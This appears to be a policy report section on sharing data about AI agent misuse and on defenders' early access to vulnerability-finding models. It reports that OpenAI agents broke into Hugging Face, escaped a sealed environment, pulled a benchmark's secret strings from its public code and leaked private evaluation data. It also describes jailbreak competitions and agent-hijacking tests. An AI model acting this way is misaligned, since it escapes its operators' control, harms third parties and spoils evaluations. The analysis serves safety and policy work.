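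## What data on agent misuse should be shared, and with whom?

The House chairs cited one documented attack in their case against Chinese models, and few others are public. Companies hold most of the records that would show how people misuse agents or how agents misbehave on their own, and they have little reason to publish them. Since the Hugging Face break-in, several groups have proposed ways to share more of this evidence without helping attackers.

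### Who holds the evidence

AI companies that host closed models have the most detailed records of agent misuse, because they can log what a user asked for, how the model reasoned and which tools it used, and can compare thousands of accounts. Anthropic used such records to study 832 accounts it had banned. But Anthropic decided which accounts to ban and what to publish, so outsiders can't tell how many attackers it missed.

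Businesses that run agents also have records. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, Uber's monitoring system covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day and reconstructs each step from prompt to outcome. Uber has published key parts of the software, which helps other firms keep similar records but doesn't give researchers any sessions to study.

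A victim's servers may record an intruder's commands, but usually not which model wrote them or what its operator wanted. In July, Hugging Face had the intruder's commands and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI did not connect the two until a week after the intrusion. OpenAI might have recognised its own agents sooner if Hugging Face could have quickly sent its findings to every large AI developer. Somebody at OpenAI would still have had to search for the agents, though, and its staff had misjudged earlier warnings.

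Academics rarely see either set of records. They mostly study agents in sandboxes, or set up decoy servers and wait for attacks. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran a decoy server for about three months and reported in early 2025 that it had recorded over 8 million attempted attacks, of which eight looked like the work of AI agents. Agents have become much more capable since then, but a decoy still mainly attracts attackers who scan the internet for easy targets, so it would not record an agent sent to break into a particular bank.

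Outsiders can therefore measure fairly well what agents can do, but they depend on companies to learn how often people misuse agents and why safeguards fail. Days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on public calls for a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, but Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that some matters remained undisclosed.

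METR thinks a thorough investigation needs much more than a company's own report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Wijk and colleagues had only some of this access during their six days at OpenAI.

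### Four kinds of data

A shared safety dataset is a collection of records that several organisations can use for defence and research. It may contain test tasks, records of what agents did, or reports of flaws, incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't).

**Test sets** are the easiest to share, because researchers can build them without anybody's private logs. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out 110 harmful tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime. They released some of the tasks and kept others private. AgentDojo, from the same year, tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as dealing with email, and 629 test cases that contain hostile instructions. Its code is public. The scores in both papers are now mainly of historical interest, because they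 come from models that are two years old.

The newer security datasets are larger. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a known vulnerability. According to Meserole's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), CyberGym's creators also used models from early 2025 to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Wang and colleagues then used CyberGym's data to build part of ExploitGym, which has 898 exploit-writing tasks. ExploitGym's code is public under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the Substack newsletter kenhuangus.

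Test sets become less useful as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview has solved all 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, an older test set, so Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, told Congress in June that many public cyber benchmarks were close to this point.

**Records of agent behaviour** can explain a model's score. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had concluded that the flaw couldn't be exploited. They also found 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by the open-weight GLM-5.1. Scores alone don't distinguish these early stops and refusals from failed attempts to write an exploit.

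Competitions are probably the best public source of attack records, because participants know that others will study their attacks. In 2025, AISI and the security company Gray Swan invited people to attack 22 agents from leading developers. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which got an agent to break its rules. This is far more material than one laboratory could produce, though people competing for prizes may choose different targets and methods than criminals would.

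**Flaw reports** describe weaknesses that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or report them to only one of the affected developers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* introduces FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system with a public demonstration. A form can ensure that a report contains the information the developer needs, but the developer still has to fix the flaw.

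**Incident reports** describe what went wrong. The public AI Incident Database relies mainly on news coverage, so it has many cases but few technical details. In 2024 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue, started an exchange for more technical reports with partners such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that MITRE removes sensitive details and names so that organisations can contribute without damaging their reputations.

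Companies also publish incidents themselves. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misaligned behaviour by its models and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Such disclosures are welcome, but the number of published incidents mostly reflects how willing companies are to publish them, and a developer that publishes none may have had just as many.

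### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a common system for reporting incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the first draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange that would analyse incidents and near misses, warn affected organisations and look for recurring failures.

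Members would have to report an incident if an AI system got into another organisation's systems without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authority to do so. They would also have to report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would still have to report an incident if its agent had treated real systems as a simulation.

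According to Cybersecurity Dive, a member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data. It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and describe its progress on fixes within 90 days. It would also have to preserve the evidence, including prompts and the agent's actions, permissions and credentials.

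The July break-in would clearly qualify, since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. If OpenAI had been a member and the deadlines had run from 20 July, when it made the connection, its confidential report would have been due on 24 July and its public findings by 19 August. OpenAI announced its involvement well before 19 August but published its technical report a week after that date. The confidential report would have made the bigger difference, because other developers could have checked their own test environments for the same weaknesses a month earlier.

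SAFE would analyse the reports and could publish tests, detection rules, recommended settings and guidance on responding to incidents. The Linux Foundation says that no single company or part of the industry should control the findings and that the same process should apply to open and closed models. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers".

NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that the programme is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. He also compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder, because it can capture everything the agent does. Aviation keeps the reporting system and flight recorders separate. NASA's system collects voluntary accounts from pilots, controllers and others, mostly about events in which nobody was hurt, while accident investigators with legal powers examine the flight recorders. SAFE would handle both near misses and serious break-ins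 but would have no power to demand evidence.

TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* identifies other differences between SAFE and aviation reporting. Aviation reports go to NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, and the regulator waives penalties for people who file qualifying reports. NASA also removes identifying details before it adds a report to the database. SAFE has no legal safe harbor and no independent body to hold the data. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to say as little as possible, especially with government observers involved.

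Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That is encouraging, but the developers with the most to disclose may not have been part of those discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*).

SAFE is not yet a working exchange. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the alliance had not set a date to start accepting reports.

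### Sharing among AI companies

The leading developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

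The agreement covers flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, including offensive hacking. A company that receives information can use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, the company may build a better filter, build a new evaluation, or generate training examples that correct a known weakness.

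These limits make it easier for competitors to be candid. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in February, reports that members have exchanged jailbreak collections and vulnerability details. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use requests. It says sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't say how many or give an example that outsiders could check.

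Independent researchers, small developers and most potential victims are not part of the agreement. Hugging Face isn't a member, so it had no direct way to connect its evidence with OpenAI's through this channel. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies first and to look for suitable ways to involve governments. It also wants to give a wider group some tools and data that are too sensitive to publish.

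Meserole argues that policymakers should strengthen existing channels because building on trusted relationships is faster than starting new institutions. This makes sense for a jailbreak that a few developers need to fix urgently, but is less convincing for attacks on other companies, because the existing channel excludes most of the people who would notice them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards for what to log would help, but they wouldn't by themselves let anyone else read the logs.

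The Open Secure AI Alliance wants much wider sharing. In the alliance's founding statement, NVIDIA called on companies and governments to invest in datasets, evaluation frameworks, attack simulators and red-teaming tools, as earlier generations invested in open-source software. NVIDIA did not propose a budget in the statement or say who would maintain the data.

There is a good case for publicly funding test sets, because they are expensive to build and their makers can't easily charge for them. For ExploitGym's browser tasks, Wang and colleagues collected 403 candidate vulnerabilities and could use only 185. They also had to rebuild every ordinary program in the set so that its flaws could be exploited. Because tests become less useful over time, a government would need to pay for regular replacements as well as the first version. It could fund this work without making every file public.

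### Should companies have to report near misses?

Voluntary sharing leaves each company to decide what others learn. Some laws require incident reports, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, finds large gaps in these laws. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

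| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (draft) | Reporting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Six AI companies | Any organisation that joins | Developers the law covers |
| Who receives the information | The other members | The exchange and those affected | A government authority |
| Is it compulsory? | No | Only for members | Yes, above a threshold |
| What others may learn | Some guidance and tools | Preliminary findings, tests and recommended controls | Often little |

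GovAI, a research organisation, wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases and rules on what data developers must keep. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels usually suit near misses better. It warns that broad legal duties would produce so many minor reports that important signals would be hard to find, and that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report.

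The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow rule because they would have to do the reporting, but the concern is reasonable, since a large developer's agents probably misbehave in small ways every day. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Regulators could require reports of a short list of serious near misses and leave the rest to voluntary sharing.

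OpenAI's experience suggests that the list should include any case of an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment. Its agents first did this in May, but its leaders did not grasp the significance until after the break-in, so a duty to report "serious" near misses might have produced no report. Staff would have found it much harder to overlook a duty to report every such case, because they wouldn't have had to judge how dangerous it was.

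A report also needs a recipient who can act on it, and the Forum points out that a reporting mandate doesn't create that capacity. It also says short deadlines can produce unreliable accounts if companies have to report as if the investigation were finished. SAFE's separate deadlines are a sensible answer to the second problem because a company can give the basic facts in four days and correct them later.

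### What sharing costs

The most obvious danger is that attackers will learn from the data. Wang and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could turn an agent's partial exploit into a working one, so even transcripts of failed attacks can be dangerous. When they adapted Linux vulnerabilities from a public exploit competition, they removed exploit details from the descriptions. They also have no complete set of solutions that could leak.

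Some dataset owners screen people who request access. OpenCyberRange manually reviews each request for PostExploitBench, a set of security tests on Hugging Face, and asks for an institutional email address. Users must agree to run the tests only in controlled environments and not to share the files. These controls prevent casual misuse, but the owner can't recall a copy after it's downloaded or easily detect whether someone has shared it. Requiring an institutional email address also makes access harder for the independent researchers who already struggle to get trusted access to models.

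Sharing test data publicly can also inflate a model's score, because the model may learn the answers in training or look them up during the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents learned from ExploitGym's public code how to obtain its secret strings, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Withheld tasks, like AgentHarm's, are the best protection, provided that their owner runs the test or tightly controls who can, but outsiders then have to trust that those tasks are fair.

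OpenCyberRange forbids users to train models on its tests or on any results from them. This keeps the scores reliable, but it also stops defenders from using the data to train better attack detectors. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows some training for safety purposes, which makes the shared material more useful for defence but less reliable for testing models. Dataset makers would do better to publish separate collections for training and testing.

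Private information makes data from real incidents harder to share than data from tests. A transcript may contain a client's code, a patient's records or a password that still works. SAFE would have members preserve credentials as evidence, so members should cancel those credentials first. Software can help remove names and secrets, and NVIDIA offers tools for anonymising data and for generating artificial records that resemble the originals. But removing the details that identify a victim may also make it harder for another company to recognise the attack.

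Different recipients can get different versions of the data. An affected company immediately needs the full details of its own exposure, while other defenders mostly need detection rules and a description of the control that failed. Academics could learn a great deal from redacted transcripts and figures on how often each kind of misuse occurs. Investigators who need the originals can read them on the developer's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did, and publish later, noting any redactions that affect their conclusions.

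Data on misuse can be shared only if someone keeps it. Customers may have good reasons to want their provider to store no requests or answers, but the provider will then have less to examine after an attack. GovAI has proposed specifying what developers must preserve, and those rules would need to define how far this privacy extends. Letting customers hold the records themselves may be the best compromise, as long as they can't delete them after an incident.

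Legal risk discourages even companies that want to share data. A report may become evidence in a lawsuit, and competitors who exchange information can face antitrust questions. Meserole asks the US government to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbors that reward early, candid reports. The protection should cover the report but not the harm itself. Otherwise, a careless developer could escape responsibility for harm by reporting it.

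### Where the comparison with software vulnerabilities fails

Security teams already have a good system for sharing information about flaws in ordinary software. A CVE entry gives a vulnerability a number and identifies the affected product and versions. A hospital can look up the number, check whether it runs an affected version and install the fix. The entry doesn't need to include an exploit or name anyone the flaw has harmed, so publishing it is usually fairly safe once a patch exists.

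Some flaws in agents are in a particular piece of software, such as a harness that runs commands from an email without asking the user, and the developer can fix them with an update. Many other failures depend on the combination of model, harness, permissions and instructions. The same model may behave well in one company's product and dangerously in another's, so listing the model as vulnerable would be misleading.

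A developer can change a hosted model at any time, so the version described in an entry may no longer be available. Old and modified copies of an open-weight model remain in use. Retraining either kind of model may make a failure rarer without removing it, so an entry can't simply mark the flaw as fixed.

Misuse is the agent problem that fits least well in a vulnerability catalogue such as CVE. An agent that breaks into a company on a criminal's instructions may be working as designed, and then there is no faulty code to assign a number to. The useful information is how the criminal got access, what the agent did and which defence might have stopped it. In software security, much of this information appears outside CVE, in threat reports and in the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

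A catalogue for agents could include a repeatable test with each entry. Microsoft's RAMPART, one of the alliance's shared tools, already turns past incidents and red-team findings into tests that rerun whenever the software changes. A hospital could run the same tests on its own agent, with its own harness and permissions, to find out whether that agent is vulnerable, which it can't determine from a version number.

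## Does giving defenders early access make software safer?

Early access to strong models, like information about a flaw, protects people only if someone acts on it before an attacker does. AI companies defend early access mainly as a way to gain time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview will soon spread, possibly to people who won't use them safely. In August OpenAI wrote that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare". The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expects AI to outpace current defences within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*.

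The argument for early access is that defenders can use a model to find flaws, confirm that they are real and fix them before attackers have a model as good. For this to work, everyone who runs the software also has to install the fixes before then. Users who don't may even be less safe than before, because a published fix helps attackers work out a flaw their machines still have.

### Finding flaws

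The evidence for early access is strongest on finding flaws. Within weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video tool FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found 5,500 more by scanning open-source software between April and October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). So far, more than 33,000 of these have been critical or high in severity.

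The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, so Anthropic calls it an undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, or about 645,000 flaws. This is possible, but partners with impressive results may have been more willing to answer. The companies also verified their own findings, and most of the flaws aren't public.

Public records confirm a sharp rise in disclosed flaws, though on a smaller scale. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high and critical flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Anthropic points out that such counts lag behind discovery, because flaws are normally disclosed only after users have had time to update.

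It's harder to say how many flaws are left. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, then 271 found by Mythos Preview. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Holley may still be right, since the number of flaws could be finite but large, and some of the 81 may be in newer code. But if each stronger model finds flaws the last one missed, defenders will have to search again whenever a stronger model is released.

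Mozilla can also change Firefox's design to avoid having to fix every bug individually. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes an earlier design change that closed off a route out of the browser's sandbox. Logs from the AI-assisted search record many failed attempts by the model to use that route.

### Confirming that they are real

Mozilla tried auditing code with older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but gave up because false alarms made the audits impractical. Newer models are much better, though people still have to check their work. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers spent two weeks using several models to test a copy of their own research platform. One model found a five-step attack path for less than £150, and the whole exercise cost under £1,000 in model fees.

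The main demand was on engineers' time. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, and it produced the most "high" and "critical" reports. Many of these were minor or impossible to exploit, but only experienced engineers who knew the code could tell, so this method took up more of their time than any other. Agents that probed the running system took longer to set up but gave clearer results. This supports giving defenders models that will demonstrate an exploit, because a demonstration saves experts much of the checking.

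Volunteer maintainers get the same noise but don't have AISI's staff. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines the ledger where Anthropic records its findings. Of 37,966 entries in November, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

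Anthropic puts its share of true positives at 94.2%, while curl accepted only 44% of the 34 reports it received. Both figures could be accurate, since a report can describe a genuine bug that the maintainers don't consider a security problem, and 34 reports on one project are a small sample. Even so, someone at curl had to read every report, including the ones it rejected. VulnCheck's figures are more useful than its tone, since it sells vulnerability data and the title of its piece is plainly unfriendly.

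### Fixing them

Anthropic's headline totals count flaws that people verified, not flaws that they fixed. Where there are figures for both, the results differ enormously:

| Work | Flaws reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing reports to open-source maintainers, by June | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
| Anthropic's ledger, by November | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, first week in June | 51 | 19 (37%) |

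The first row comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the second from VulnCheck, and the third from Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

The 0.6% is almost certainly an underestimate. The ledger holds far more entries than the 5,500 flaws Anthropic has verified in open-source software, so maintainers probably haven't seen many of them. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE catalogue to Anthropic, and such entries usually appear once a fix is ready, so the number of fixes is probably well above 217. Even 442 fixes would be only 1.2% of the ledger, though, and the backlog is growing. Since September, Anthropic has added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes.

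Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws. This low count is only weak evidence that defenders are getting to flaws before attackers do, because attackers ignore most published flaws anyway.

The Glasswing partners have probably fixed a much larger share of their 129,000, because most of them were searching software that they own and pay people to maintain. OpenAI's figures for Codex Security, its code-scanning product, are consistent with this. OpenAI says human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 of the product's findings as fixed, but this doesn't give a fix rate without the number of genuine flaws it found.

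Responding quickly to a large batch of bug reports can take several engineering teams, which most open-source projects don't have. When Anthropic sent Mozilla more than 100 bugs early in the year, Mozilla pulled in several teams and fixed most of the bugs within weeks. "We did mobilize as sort of an incident response", Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

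Patch the Planet did comparatively well partly because outside engineers did much of the work. In its first week, they filed 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) as well as the 51 issues. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose of security findings" that overstretched maintainers have to sort through. OpenAI's agents wrote patches for 948 Linux flaws, but maintainers still have to take the time to understand each patch before accepting it, because a bad fix can break working systems or add a new flaw.

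The AI companies don't dispute that fixing vulnerabilities is the slow part. In May, Anthropic called "the relative ease of finding vulnerabilities compared with the difficulty of fixing them" a major challenge (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Later that month, its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warned that a huge wave of flaws could soon overwhelm existing security systems (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat as AI discovers software vulnerabilities*). These admissions deserve weight because a company that sells the search tool has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

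### The PHP emergency

The best-documented test of the whole chain involved PHP, a free programming language used by more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded through Patch the Planet. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that Google's Wiz team independently found both flaws some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Since two teams found the same flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker might soon have found it too.

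Restricted models may not have been necessary to find the PHP flaws. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes Patch the Planet as a programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's gated cyber models, but Calif says it used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. If so, OpenAI contributed money and coordination rather than early access, and the case is better evidence for paying experts than for vetting them.

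The flaws stayed secret for about two months. During that time, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while OpenAI, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others prepared protections. On 20 October a post about the flaws leaked on the discussion site Hacker News. The EU's and Britain's cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, many sites went offline, and PHP published the fixes the next day. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before PHP released the fixes.

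By 26 October, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses, but despite fears of mass break-ins, there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement that had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. The confirmed successes were on decoys, including 35 on servers that one researcher had deliberately made easy to exploit.

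The flaws were very hard to exploit, so the quick fix may not deserve all the credit. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria thought defenders had "lucked out" because, as far as he could tell, none of the public exploits worked. Calif and Trail of Bits had working exploits but kept them private. Trail of Bits' chief executive said his company's exploit worked against ordinary production servers, so a capable attacker could presumably build one too.

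News since then has been mostly reassuring. Researchers found a third, related flaw, but PHP didn't consider it urgent enough for another emergency release (Fadilpašić (2026), *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that there were no mass break-ins in November. Some intruders may still have undetected access to servers that they entered before the owners updated.

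PHP was also better prepared than most projects. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a grant-funded security team, and it had commissioned an audit of PHP's core the year before. The flaws evidently predated that audit and remained after it, since PHP had to release fixes for versions several years old, though the auditors may not have examined the affected code.

### Installing the fixes

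Web developer Eser Deniz updated more than 300 websites within 24 hours of the PHP release. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) credits an inventory of which version each server ran and automated updates that were already prepared. Someone without an inventory would first have had to find the servers. PHP versions 8.1 and older no longer have normal support. For some of them, PHP published only source code fixes, which owners had to build into their own copies.

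Many copies of PHP run on devices other than ordinary web servers. Sanabria lists old home routers, storage devices and company appliances, whose owners depend on the manufacturer for an update. He considers these devices low risk as long as they aren't exposed to untrusted networks.

Industrial systems are patched even more slowly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations in which only 15% installed fixes at least monthly. In most sectors, the usual interval was three months or longer. Nearly half of the organisations blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about downtime. Even with a stronger AI model, a power company can't restart a control system whenever a supplier publishes a patch.

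### Is the lead long enough?

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. The PHP case gives a rough idea of how much defenders can do in that time. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, and PHP's fixes came out on 21 October, just under four months later. If AISI's estimate holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-5.6 between late October and late January, which would give users between a few days and about three months to install the fixes. An operator that patches every quarter would be protected in time only if the lag were close to 7 months.

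When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, many partners had already been using it for several weeks. A little under five months later, at the end of August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting known browser flaws. The partners' lead on that skill therefore probably lasted between five and six months. Around the time of Z.ai's release, Anthropic's ledger listed about 26,000 findings (37,966 minus nearly 12,000) and 202 recorded fixes (217 minus 15). Even if the true number of fixes was ten times higher, more than 90% of the findings were still open when the lead ended.

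These calculations assume that the lag on attack tests also applies to finding new flaws, where nobody has measured it as carefully. They leave out any time when only the developer had the model. They also assume that attackers have nothing better than open-weight models, but some will use stolen accounts or find ways past a closed model's safeguards. However, an attacker with an equal model still has to find the same flaws and turn them into exploits, and many of the open findings may not be exploitable.

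The lead may also be shorter in practice than in tests that give every model the same allowance. The security company XBOW found that cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, can now beat a stronger model when run for longer, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. The harness also matters. In an Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities, while a coordinated group found 266 with about four times as many tokens. Attackers and defenders can both use these methods, but defenders also have to wait for someone to review their patches.

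Early access probably makes some software safer. Mozilla can fix a flaw in weeks and send the new version to most users automatically, well before the early-access period ends. A fix may take years for a small library that a volunteer maintains and a manufacturer has built into factory equipment. For software like that, a few months of early access mostly adds to the known flaws still waiting to be fixed.

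### Free scans, credits and people

The companies have offered help to defenders who aren't in their programmes or can't pay. Open-source projects can sign up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner to get free, regular scans by the company's strongest models. Another new programme sends engineers and threat research to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidised access covers many of the same groups.

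Scans help maintainers who have time to act on them. VulnCheck objects that OSS Scanner leaves maintainers to validate the findings, and cites curl's rejections as evidence. Patch the Planet spares maintainers some of this work by having engineers check the findings first. But skilled engineers are much scarcer than model time, so this approach will be hard to extend to thousands of small projects.

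In its original Glasswing commitments, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Credits cost an AI company less than their list price and may win it customers. But maintainers are short of time, and credits can't pay for their hours. Part of the $4 million went to Alpha-Omega, the open-source security project that funds PHP's security team and helps maintainers sort through AI-generated reports. If fixing vulnerabilities is the bottleneck, as Anthropic says, the next donation should fund more teams like PHP's before more scanning.
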